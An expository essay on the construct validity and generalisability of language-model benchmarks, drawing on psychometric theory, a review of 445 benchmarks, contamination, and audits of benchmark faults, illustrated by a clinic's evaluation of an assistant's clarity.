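# Construct validity and generalisability of evaluation criteria for language models

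## What does it mean for an evaluation to be valid, and for its results to generalise?

People who build, buy or regulate language models run evaluations to find out how good the models are at particular things. Evaluators can't observe a model's reasoning, safety or clarity directly, as they can its response time, so they give it tasks, score its answers and infer these qualities from the scores. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports that inference. The term comes from psychology, where designers of intelligence and personality tests faced the same problem in the 1950s.

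A *construct* is an abstract property, such as reasoning ability, that has to be inferred from behaviour. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of *items* (single questions or tasks) with a *metric*, the rule that turns the answers into a numerical score. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics. Its construct is "multi-step mathematical reasoning", its items are word problems with short answers, and its metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the correct one. Exact match suits problems with one right number. For open-ended answers, such as a letter to a patient, evaluators often use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, sometimes weighted, that a person or another language model applies to each answer. *Operationalisation* is the whole step from a defined concept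 to concrete tasks and scoring rules.

Suppose a clinic uses an assistant built on a language model to answer patients' messages about appointments, test results and medicines. Its managers want to know whether the answers are clear. They collect two hundred messages, let the assistant answer them, and ask two nurses to score every answer from 1 to 5 using a short rubric. The average score is 4.2, and the managers want to conclude that patients understand what the assistant writes.

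### A consistent score can still be wrong

A bathroom scale with a bent spring may show four kilograms too much every morning. Its readings are *reliable*, since repeating the measurement gives the same result, but they are wrong. Averaging ten readings does not help, because averaging reduces random error but not constant error.

The clinic could easily adopt a measure like this scale. A readability formula based on syllables per word and words per sentence always gives the same answer the same score. But it would also give an excellent score to a reply in short, simple words that leaves out how many tablets to take.

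Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the article that set out the idea of construct validity, describes a test of how well students interpret data. An analysis of the test's items showed that scores depended on reasoning skill but also, strongly, on a tendency to answer "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Such a habit can make scores more consistent even though it has nothing to do with reasoning. Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) uses the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than the construct. The opposite fault is construct underrepresentation, where the test misses part of what it should cover. Messick thinks every assessment has both faults to some degree.

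Validity requires some reliability. If the two nurses' scores for the same answer are unrelated, they cannot measure clarity or anything else about the answer. But Cronbach and Meehl warn that high agreement among the items of a test may lower its validity, and that we can judge how far the items ought to agree only from the theory of the construct. Ten rubric criteria that all concern sentence length would agree closely but cover only a small part of what makes an answer clear.

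### Validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score

The joint standards of the American educational and psychological testing associations define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of test scores for a proposed use (reported in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). The same scores can therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, although people commonly speak of "a valid test".

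Messick gives the example of a test of subject knowledge that contains passages that are hard to read. If the scores are meant to measure knowledge, the reading difficulty is a defect because it makes poor readers' scores too low. If the only purpose of the scores is to predict performance in a job that demands both reading and knowledge, the reading difficulty is relevant, and the same answers to the same items give acceptable scores. In the clinic, an average of 4.2 might be decent support for the claim that nurses find the answers well written. It is weaker support for the claim that patients will take their medicine correctly, and weaker still for any claim about a different clinic.

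Evidence that a test is valid for one use does not automatically show that it is valid for another. In the example given in *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions*, evidence that a medical school examination can identify students fit to pass a paediatrics placement would not justify using it to license paediatricians for independent practice. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply the same rule to systems that generate text and images, saying that anyone who uses a measuring instrument in a new context has to examine its validity again. Validity also comes in degrees. Cronbach and Meehl told investigators to state as definitely as possible how valid a test is, rather than conclude that it "is valid".

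Some theorists reject this way of talking. According to *Whose consensus is it anyway*, a commentary on the debate, "validity" has two meanings. One is a factual claim that a test measures what it is claimed to measure. The other is an evaluation of how well someone has justified an interpretation. The factual meaning is not the official one, though many psychometricians, the specialists in psychological measurement, still believe it is. People using different meanings can easily misunderstand each other, which accounts for part of the theoretical dispute described below.

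### Kinds of evidence

Evidence for validity comes in several kinds, and they can disagree.

| Evidence | Question | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items and criteria cover the relevant parts of the construct? | Does the rubric include doses and next steps as well as wording? |
| Convergent | Do different measures of the same construct agree? | Do nurses' scores rise and fall with patients' own ratings of clarity? |
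| Discriminant | Do measures of different constructs come apart? | Do clarity scores differ from scores for politeness? |
| Predictive | Does the score forecast a later outcome of interest? | Do patients phone back less often after high-scoring answers? |
| Ecological | Do the tasks and conditions resemble real use? | Are the messages real ones, spelling mistakes and all? |

Face validity means only that a test looks reasonable to someone who inspects it. Wallach and colleagues recommend asking for such opinions and then adding less subjective evidence.

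Cronbach and Meehl invented an example that shows how convergent and discriminant evidence work together. Test X has a correlation of .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology examination. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.) That is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but suppose a psychologist claims that X measures proneness to anxiety. A sceptic can suggest that it measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Further studies find that X correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by students' fraternity brothers, .68 with an established anxiety questionnaire, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The positive correlations fit the anxiety interpretation, but only the near-zero ones make the ambition interpretation implausible.

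Such correlations can also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct, because the square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. Cronbach and Meehl take a supposed test of creativity and define creativity as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least .40² = 16% of its reliable variance is irrelevant. If it correlates .60 with a laboratory task that is an imperfect but relevant measure of creativity, then .60² = 36% is a tentative lower limit for the relevant share, which therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The lower limit is tentative because the test and the task might overlap in something unrelated to creativity. Similarly, if the clinic defines clarity as independent of length, and its clarity scores correlate .70 with word count, about half of the variance in those scores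 is suspect.

Makers of language model benchmarks often present no evidence of construct validity. Bean and colleagues found such evidence in only 53.4% of the articles they reviewed, even counting articles that offered only an argument that the design captured users' intentions better.

### Three accounts of what makes a measurement valid

The table leaves open what all this evidence is supposed to establish. Psychologists have given three main answers.

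For Cronbach and Meehl, saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. They call an interlocking system of such laws a *nomological network*. The laws may be statistical, and they may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs. A construct is admissible only if some of the laws in its network involve observables. For example, "clarity" might get its meaning from the laws that clear answers lead to fewer follow-up questions, that unexplained medical terms reduce clarity, and that patients can repeat clear instructions in their own words. Investigators validate a test by deriving predictions from the network and checking them. If a prediction fails, the test or the network may be wrong, and the investigators have some freedom in choosing which to revise. Even if the predictions succeed, the construct is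 "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'".

Cronbach and Meehl use temperature to show how a measure can replace the standard first used to validate it. People first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of which things felt hotter. But observers agreed more closely on its readings than on their own sensations, melting points measured with it were nearly constant, and kinetic theory eventually explained why mercury expands. People came to trust the thermometer more than touch. Cronbach and Meehl describe this as a legitimate way of lifting ourselves by our bootstraps. Similarly, a clinic might start with nurses' ratings as the standard and later replace them with a better measure.

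An acknowledged limitation of the network account is that public validation requires people to accept substantially the same network. If one person uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces the second person that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not.

Samuel Messick, of the Educational Testing Service, developed the second account in a book-length essay, *Validity* (1987), and in a 1989 chapter of the same title. He defines validity as a judgement about how well evidence and reasoning support an interpretation of test scores and the actions based on it. He combines the older kinds of validity into one with six aspects: the coverage of content, the processes by which test-takers arrive at answers, the fit between the scoring rule and the structure of the construct, the range over which results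 generalise, the relations with other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Bad consequences count against validity only when they come from a defect in the test. For example, if patients with limited English suffer because the clinic's test contained no messages from such patients, this counts against validity because the test underrepresented the construct.

Michael Kane turned this approach into a procedure in which the evaluator writes out the argument from answers to decision, finds its assumptions, and tests the doubtful ones. In one example, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in remedial algebra or calculus. Messick objects that none of them concerned the total score, which lets strength in some algebra skills make up for weakness in others. An average clarity score has the same problem, since a warm opening can make up for a missing dose.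 Kane's approach has spread into medicine, and *The argument-based approach to validity*, a paper on measurement in health, notes that it informs recent guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on patient-focused drug development. Investigators who follow Kane's approach first state what they want to measure, in what context, and how they will interpret the score.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a much simpler account, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury rise, and it was valid before anybody had a theory of heat. On this view, the other two accounts are mistaken because they describe how people come to *believe* that a test is valid rather than what makes it valid. The clinic would have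 to ask what produces the nurses' scores. If longer answers score higher merely because they look thorough, the score does not measure clarity, however well it correlates with other things.

### Which account suits language models?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers who test language models' capabilities should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity.

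The objection to the causal account is that it demands too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. A defender could appeal to interpretability research, which looks inside trained models for the parts that produce a given behaviour. Freiesleben replies that this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a location, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and has not yet shown a robust link between internal structure and a complex capability. A defender could also stop attributing capabilities to models, but attributing them helps people to describe and predict what models do. Or the defender could say that a capability is simply the behaviour itself. But a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another, so this would reduce the causal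 account to a set of statistical associations, much like a nomological network.

Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane's account gives little help in defining the construct. Judging whether a score justifies the word "reasoning" requires some theory of reasoning, and Kane accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. The account also includes so many ethical and practical considerations that it is hard to say where construct validity is established.

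Freiesleben argues that networks are also practical for language models, because it is easy to run another benchmark on the same model. Psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, so their networks stay sparse. Researchers could start from a theory of human abilities, as Freiesleben does for reasoning. This would keep terms such as "reasoning" close to their everyday meaning, though abilities may be related differently in models than in people.

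Borsboom's side has a strong reply, which Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Two benchmarks can agree because both reward memorised answers, and a whole set of expected correlations can appear even if the supposed property doesn't cause them. Freiesleben concedes that coherence falls short of the causal standard, but argues that it is at least necessary, because any real causal structure would produce systematic correlations. This doesn't always hold for a single pair of tests. Cronbach and Meehl mention a case where a second attribute raises scores on one test and lowers them on the other, so that two tests of the same construct barely correlate. And even where coherence is necessary, many wrong interpretations will satisfy it. A better approach is to intervene, for example by shortening the assistant's answers without changing their content and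 checking whether the clarity scores change. We can learn a good deal from the result without settling whether clarity "exists".

Messick's defenders can reply that his account already includes the construct's network. He makes convergent and discriminant evidence basic to validation, and treats the intended consequences of testing as part of that network. Freiesleben's charge of neglecting the construct seems fair against an argument about only one use of a score, but less fair against Messick. Kane doubts that the causal theorists' question has much to do with most testing, and Zhao's *Measuring the non-existent* quotes his remark that in many testing situations "talk of Truth seems hollow". A clinic cannot work out from the network alone which score is good enough, or who would be hurt if the score misled. Freiesleben accepts that the network account would have to borrow from Messick and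 Kane to address the legal and ethical implications of benchmark scores.

A clinic is in that position from the first day. Freiesleben's case is persuasive for a broad claim that a model can reason, because people disagree about what "reason" means and building a network requires them to specify it. For a decision about one assistant, it makes more sense to start with the intended use and then use the network to find predictions to test. The accounts can be combined in this way, and Freiesleben cites Kane and the philosopher S. Brian Hood for the view that they complement each other. However, Borsboom's and Messick's definitions of validity cannot both be the correct one.

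### What a result might generalise over

The managers care about the answers that patients will receive next month, rather than the two hundred that the nurses scored. Messick treats generalising from the scored answers to future ones as part of validity, since evidence about generalisation sets the limits of what a score means. Any condition of the measurement that could have been different, such as the choice of nurses, is a *facet*, and a result may generalise across one facet but not another.

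Items are the most familiar facet, and the question is whether another two hundred messages would have given a similar average. For content validity, Cronbach and Meehl advised defining a universe of items and sampling from it systematically. Wallach and colleagues likewise tell evaluators to specify a population and a sampling design, because these determine whether measurements generalise beyond the observed data, and to what. If a receptionist picks out two hundred tidy messages, the sample represents only tidy messages. Even with good sampling, chance differences remain, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

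Prompts, the instructions and questions given to a model, are another facet. The clinic puts the same written instruction before every patient's message. If it intends to keep that wording, it does not need to know how the assistant would perform under a different one. Someone who publishes a score for the underlying model needs to know how performance varies with the instruction, because the people reading the score will all write their own. The clinic cannot, however, fix how patients word their messages.

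The results can also depend on who the raters are. Two other nurses might be stricter, but replacing nurses with patients changes more than strictness, because nurses already know what "take on an empty stomach" implies. The clinic would discover this difference only by asking patients, however closely the nurses agreed with each other.

An average score can hide differences between user groups. An answer can be clear to a retired teacher and baffling to someone who learned English last year, and if most of the test messages come from people like the teacher, the overall score will still look fine. Settings also differ. A second clinic may treat other illnesses, or have the answers read aloud over the telephone. The supplier may also replace the model behind the assistant while keeping the product's name. The score of 4.2 then describes a version that patients no longer use, and testing is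 needed to find out whether it applies to the new one.

Statisticians can estimate how much each facet contributes to the variation in scores if the evaluator has varied it. Varying facets costs money, and Messick points out that any assessment with long, realistic tasks faces a conflict, because the more time each task takes, the fewer tasks there are to generalise from. With forty hours of nurses' time, the clinic could study sixty answers closely and interview the patients who received them, or it could have nurses skim a thousand. The clinic would learn far more about why particular answers confuse people from the interviews, but skimming a thousand answers would give it a much better estimate of how often that happens.

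## How is an abstract concept turned into a benchmark, and where does this go wrong?

The clinic's managers gave two nurses a short rubric and a scale from 1 to 5, but nobody wrote down what "clear" meant. Wallach and colleagues think that people who evaluate machine learning systems also often go directly from a broad idea to a scoring procedure, which makes it hard to say what the scores measure. They recommend a four-level framework instead, adapted from a 2001 article by Robert Adcock and David Collier on measurement in political science.

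### Four levels between a word and a score

The *background concept* is the whole range of things people might mean by a word. The *systematised concept* is one explicit definition from that range, including what an observer would see if the concept were present. *Measurement instruments* are the materials and procedures used to obtain values, such as annotator instructions, scoring rules and classifiers, and the *measurements* are those values. Evaluators systematise when they settle on a definition, operationalise when they build instruments for it, and then apply the instruments to a sample of outputs. They should question the validity of their choices throughout, and they often have to return to an earlier step, for example because a definition turns out to be too expensive to measure.

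Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every social group and every idea of what is demeaning. An evaluator might narrow it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and to text with "dehumanizing or offensive associations". This is still vague, so the evaluator looks in sociolinguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can recognise, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern gets an *indicator*, a variable that records how often the pattern occurs in an output, and the evaluator adds up the indicators to get the amount of demeaning text. After this, the evaluator decides who should do the counting (sociolinguists, members of the groups, or cheaper crowdworkers), writes guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and runs pilot studies.

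Separating the definition of a concept from the instruments that measure it lets more people scrutinise a benchmark. A person with a disability can object, without reading any code, that the list of demeaning patterns leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational", and a programmer can find a bug that keeps one indicator out of the sum without having a view on what is demeaning. If the evaluator never writes the definition down, outsiders can only guess at it from the guidelines and the code. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks of stereotyping, gave only a general definition of a stereotype. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether, for instance, a true generalisation about a group counts as one, and they may have disagreed.

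A word can have several legitimate definitions. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, mentions that "hate speech" can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A polite essay arguing that some minority should lose the vote denies the group's standing without promoting violence, so evaluators using different definitions will disagree about whether it is hate speech, even if they all apply their definitions perfectly.

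### Two definitions of a clear answer

Staff at the clinic might call an answer clear because it is short, free of jargon, complete or well ordered, or because the patient understood it. They could define clarity more precisely by what is in the answer (the *text definition*) or by what the patient can do after reading it (the *reader definition*).

| Level | Text definition | Reader definition |
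|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything that staff and patients mean by "clear" | Everything that staff and patients mean by "clear" |
| Systematised concept | A clear answer uses everyday words, explains medical terms and states every action, amount and time that the patient needs | An answer is clear to the extent that the patient who asked can say correctly what to do, how much and when |
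| Indicators | Unexplained medical terms; missing details | Actions, amounts and times that the patient states correctly |
| Instrument | Two trained nurses with a checklist and examples | A short telephone interview and an answer key |
| Measurement | "No unexplained terms, one missing detail" | "Three of four points correct" |

Both definitions are defensible. Nurses can apply the checklist to hundreds of answers before any patient sees them, and the developer can use the results to see what to fix. The interviews are slow, but they come closer to the reason the clinic cares about clarity.

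The checklist and the interview will sometimes give opposite results. "Take one tablet on an empty stomach at 8 in the morning" passes the checklist because it is complete and contains no medical terms, but a patient who thinks an empty stomach means just before breakfast will fail the interview. "Your INR is 2.4, so stay on the same dose" fails the checklist because it leaves out the dose and doesn't explain INR, a measure of blood clotting. Someone who has taken the same blood thinner for ten years may still understand it and pass the interview.

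If this happens often, the managers can't conclude that one instrument is broken, because the two measure different things. Wallach and colleagues point out that a disagreement between two instruments can be attributed to the instruments alone only if they share a definition. The managers could test the checklist by giving it to two other nurses, or by comparing it with a program that counts the same terms and omissions.

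The rule for combining the indicators also has to fit the definition, a requirement Wallach and colleagues call structural validity. The text definition requires *every* needed detail, so the nurses should fail any answer that lacks one rather than add up points.

The right definition depends on the decision the clinic is making. If the managers want to end the nurses' follow-up calls after each answer, they need to know what patients understood, and the checklist is a poor substitute for that. The checklist is good enough if they want to compare two drafts of the assistant's instructions by Friday. Patients may also have criteria that neither definition covers.

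### Designing a reasoning test from a theory

A clinic can define clarity for its own purposes, but someone who publishes a benchmark of "reasoning" has less freedom because readers already expect certain abilities from a good reasoner. Freiesleben notes that psychologists consider it bad practice to write a test for such a complex ability directly, because the designer is likely to leave out relevant parts of it. This omission is called construct underrepresentation, and it happens easily when designers choose data because they are available. For example, a "reasoning" benchmark containing only mathematics problems would not test planning or arguments in words.

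Freiesleben therefore wants designers to start from a theory, and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities as an example, which has three layers. The bottom layer consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism (a short deductive argument). The middle layer consists of broad abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and processing speed. The top layer is a general factor, often interpreted as general intelligence, which explains why people who are strong in one broad ability tend to be strong in others.

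In the first of the design's four steps, the researchers write down which tasks belong to reasoning, how much weight each task gets, and how reasoning should relate to other abilities. In Freiesleben's example, they expect reasoning to be positively related to working memory and unrelated to emotional intelligence.

Next the researchers build a benchmark for each task. An item for sequence continuation might be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, where the answer 21 gets an error of 0 and any other answer an error of 1. They average the errors over all items to get a score. They also have to justify their choice of items and scoring rule, and check that an independently built benchmark of sequence continuation gives similar results. Anyone who wants to use the score to pick a model for filling in tax forms also has to check that it predicts success at that.

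In the third step, they compute each model's reasoning score as the weighted average of its task scores, then compare the correlations between abilities across many models with the expected ones. Finally, they deal with any conflicts, for example if reasoning and working memory are unrelated. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks before the network, because methods for validating benchmarks are still immature.

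One objection to using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory is that it describes how abilities vary together in people, and they may not vary together in the same way in language models. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that a model can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be unusual in a person. Freiesleben replies that a mature theory is a better starting point than none, and that using it keeps the word "reasoning" close to its everyday meaning.

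This reply is convincing for the list of tasks. If a company announces that its model reasons well, customers will expect it to handle syllogisms, plans and sums, so a test should cover all three, regardless of what happens inside the model. The reply is less convincing for the expected correlations, which come from data on people. When models break the pattern, the benchmarks may be fine and the human theory may not apply, so the advice to suspect the benchmarks first seems too quick. A designer can use the theory as a checklist of what to cover and treat its correlations as hypotheses about models.

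However, the designer cannot just give a model an existing intelligence test. Wallach and colleagues warn against using human tests on AI systems without rethinking them, and Freiesleben adds that models may have seen the test questions during training.

### What 445 benchmarks look like at each step

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published the most thorough review so far of how carefully benchmark makers take these steps. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, all from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened the titles and abstracts and left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read these, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each one.

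Most papers had only one main reviewer, but a second reviewer independently coded 46 of them, so we can check how far two experts agree. Bean and colleagues report the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Here P is the share of papers on which the two reviewers agree and k is the number of possible answers. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected if both had picked answers at random. Mean agreement over 30 questions was moderate, at 0.524. Reviewers agreed very well on simple facts, such as whether the benchmark is publicly available (0.94), but poorly on questions that require interpretation.

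By the reviewers' count, 78.2% of the papers define the phenomenon they want to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. The counts in the appendix give a slightly higher share, with 225 contested definitions and 203 widely agreed ones, so "about half" is the safest reading. The 78.2% is less reliable, because the two reviewers agreed on whether a paper defines its phenomenon in only 53.7% of cases, which gives a kappa of (0.537 − 0.5) / 0.5, or about 0.07. If each had said yes at random to 78% of the papers, they would have agreed about 66% of the time. Experts evidently have different ideas of what counts as a definition. This may be why Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, an essay about the review for a general audience, that about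 half of the papers lacked a clear one.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query for a request in ordinary language. In 40.7%, at least some tasks are artificial, such as reading fictional conversations and answering questions about what the participants believe. Artificial tasks are sometimes the best way to isolate an ability, but claims about real use then require a larger inference from the score. The reviewers often disagreed about how realistic a task was (kappa 0.15).

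**Choice of items.** A *convenience sample* consists of whatever items were readily available, rather than items drawn from a defined population. Bean and colleagues give two different figures for the share of benchmarks that use one. In their results section, they report that 12.3% rely entirely on convenience samples and "another 27.0%" rely on them in part, which makes 39.3%. In their recommendations section, they give 27.0% as the overall share, and *EvalSafetyGap (2026)*, a survey of evaluation failures, repeats this lower figure. The difference hardly matters, because inter-rater agreement on the sampling question was very low (a kappa of 0.12).

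Convenience samples can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore cannot predict how well language models handle larger numbers, which are harder for them.

**Scoring.** Exact matching is used to score at least some answers in 81.3% of the benchmarks, and is the only scoring method in 40.7%. It works well only if a program can find the answer in what the model writes. In one test in *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), a program looked for a fixed text pattern in a model's answers to TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. It found an answer in only 44% of cases and marked the rest wrong, whatever the model had said. Such a score reflects formatting at least as much as truthfulness.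 Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a structured format, which can itself be difficult for a model.

Only 16.0% of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues make statistical comparisons, so readers usually can't tell whether a small lead is more than luck. Barely half (53.4%) offer evidence of validity. Bean and colleagues write that 31.2% compare their results with a more realistic setting, but the appendix shows that most of these papers were counted because the reviewers considered the benchmark itself realistic. The reviewers recorded an actual comparison in 23 papers.

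The review also covers only leading academic conferences, so it misses benchmarks that companies release on their own or that researchers publish in specialist venues, including medical journals. It includes nothing after 2024. The automatic screening may have excluded relevant papers, though it did reasonably well on a sample of 50 that people had also sorted. Because agreement on the interpretive questions was low, the exact percentages deserve little weight. The broad finding that nearly every paper had a weakness at some step is much more reliable.

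### Contamination

Even a well-defined and well-sampled benchmark can lose validity once its questions are public. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included the test items or something very close to them. The model may then recall an answer, so its score no longer shows whether it could have worked the answer out. How much this matters depends on the construct. Recall is a legitimate way to answer a question about the capital of Laos, but a reasoning benchmark doesn't measure reasoning if the answers come from memory.

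This can happen without anyone cheating. Developers train models on so much text that they are unlikely to remove every copy of every test, and Bean, Hafner and colleagues call contamination "basically inevitable". Methods also gradually become specialised to a benchmark when many researchers try out ideas on it and keep those that raise the score, even if no model ever trains on its items. The clinic's developer could cause the same problem within a month by rewriting the assistant's instructions twenty times and always keeping the version that scores best on the same two hundred messages. The final score would then overestimate how well the assistant will handle next month's messages.

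Benchmark makers can guard against contamination by keeping some items secret or regularly generating new ones. They can also put a *canary string*, a unique sequence of characters, into their files. The string helps developers filter the files out of training data, and others can check whether a model has learned it. To detect contamination after the fact, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and see whether scores fall, but a fall is good evidence only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. The clinic can use the simplest defence, which is to set aside fifty messages and not look at the results on them until the developer has finished.

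### Eight recommendations, applied to GSM8K

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, with a checklist, and apply them to GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems.

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's makers did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Described problems that use basic arithmetic and probe informal reasoning | An estimate of how much each problem depends on reading and how much on logic |
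| Measure only the phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator | Letting every model answer with an expression, which the scoring program works out |
| Build a representative set of items | Gave the writers varied starting points and had people check the problems | Reworded versions of the same problems |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote everything from scratch | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | No safeguard that the review mentions | A canary string and secret items |
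| Compare models statistically | Used many problems and reported the spread over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyse the errors | Nothing | A classification of mistakes, which later researchers produced |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compared it with older sets of problems in quality and scale | An explanation of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

The recommendation about calculators shows how a small scoring choice can change the construct. Under exact matching, a model that sets up a problem correctly but multiplies wrongly gets no credit. This is an error in the measurement if the claim is about reasoning, but not if it is about arithmetic.

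Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics problems, but that its makers should have been clearer when they moved from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". They also think contamination has probably inflated scores over time, since models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions that other researchers wrote.

Wallach and colleagues are more critical of GSM8K, counting it among several mathematics benchmarks whose makers never fully systematised the concept they wanted to measure. MATH's makers speak of "problem-solving abilities", and FrontierMath's are interested in what AI could contribute to mathematical research, yet people use all of these benchmarks as evidence of "mathematical reasoning". In some cases, scores on mathematics benchmarks have also correlated with how often particular numbers occur in a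 model's training data, which should have nothing to do with reasoning. The two verdicts are compatible because GSM8K's definition is detailed enough to support a claim about school mathematics but not one about reasoning.

Applying the whole checklist takes a lot of work, and Bean and colleagues don't expect anyone to satisfy every item. They ask benchmark makers to publish the completed list and explain each item they skipped. For the clinic, the easiest improvement is probably the error analysis. One nurse could read the forty lowest-scoring answers in an afternoon and note whether each is actually unclear, or just long or wrong.

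### Faults in newer benchmarks

Benchmarks have become more complicated since 2024. Many now ask a model to carry out a long job on a computer, with software that checks the result. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, examined 168 benchmarks, which they took from five model releases of 2026 and from papers at the NeurIPS conference of 2025. Their auditor was itself an AI agent. It read the instructions, reference answers and scoring code of 34,285 tasks and looked for three kinds of fault:

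- The instructions leave out something that the scoring requires. For example, the task says "sort the records", but the test accepts only one particular order.
- The environment doesn't fit the task, as when the instructions tell the model to use a program that isn't installed.
- The scoring is wrong or too strict, and rejects a correct solution because of a missing line break at the end.

The agent found that 25.7% of the tasks had a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable. The rate was lowest in mathematics (13.2%), where most answers are single numbers, and highest in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%). In the safety benchmarks, about half of the faults were in the scoring, which often relies on rubrics or language models as judges.

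Since an AI agent made these judgements, they need checking. People reviewed 56 of the major findings, all from 12 well-known benchmarks, and upheld 73% strictly and 91% at least in part. If the strict rate held everywhere, the true share of tasks with major faults would be nearer a fifth than a quarter. But the agent also misses faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, had independently corrected 21 problems, and a version of the agent that could also read records of earlier attempts found 14 of them. According to *Who Guards the Benchmarks? (2026)*, human experts rechecked 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench, which had already passed an independent review, and changed the question, the answer or both in 17.

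Faults like these change the scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the tasks that the agent had flagged, average performance on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose by 9.9%, and some models changed places in the ranking. The rise alone is weak evidence that the flagged tasks were faulty, because removing any group of hard tasks raises the average. The agent's agreement with OpenAI is stronger evidence. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark internally and named two tasks as examples of unreliable grading, and the agent had flagged both without having seen OpenAI's explanation.

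The audit by Wang and colleagues examined instructions and scoring, so it does not update the review by Bean and colleagues, which examined whether benchmarks measure the abilities they claim to measure. A task can have flawless instructions and scoring and still have little to do with the ability in the benchmark's title. Wang and colleagues also excluded benchmarks with inherently subjective scoring, which would rule out most tests of clarity.

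Audits can also go wrong. Li and colleagues tested five safety benchmarks by making small changes to the items, such as relabelling the answer options, and checking whether the scores changed. In two of the benchmarks, the relabelling never reached the scoring program, so the scores could not change and the benchmarks would have seemed perfectly robust to anyone who saw only the results. Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing the first, and noticed it only because they inspected the individual probabilities. They studied only two models, and their paper shows that such errors occur, not how common they are. These errors are a good reason to check a few raw outputs before believing any table of results, even when the results are reassuring.

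### Can any benchmark stand for general ability?

More care could fix the faults described so far. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that some claims cannot be fixed this way, because no benchmark could support them. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a room for carrots, a hall for tall things, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

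Early benchmarks had modest aims. In the 1960s and 1970s, buyers compared computers by running standard programs on them before deciding which to buy. From the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and translation competed on shared data, and a referee scored the entries. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers later began to treat a few popular benchmarks as measures of general progress. They took ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to represent visual understanding, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks, to represent language understanding. But every benchmark consists of data that particular people selected for particular purposes, and "understanding language" has no boundary, so a high score on GLUE can't show that a model understands language in general.

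GLUE is weak evidence of general language understanding because nobody can draw a random sample of everything that involves understanding language. Nobody can say what belongs in that population, or how much weight a legal contract should get compared with a joke. This argument is much harder to answer than the objection that benchmarks are finite. An opinion poll of a thousand people can tell us a good deal about a country of fifty million, because the country has a definite population and the pollsters can sample it at random. The argument also doesn't depend on what models can do, since GLUE would be weak evidence even for a model that understood language as well as anyone.

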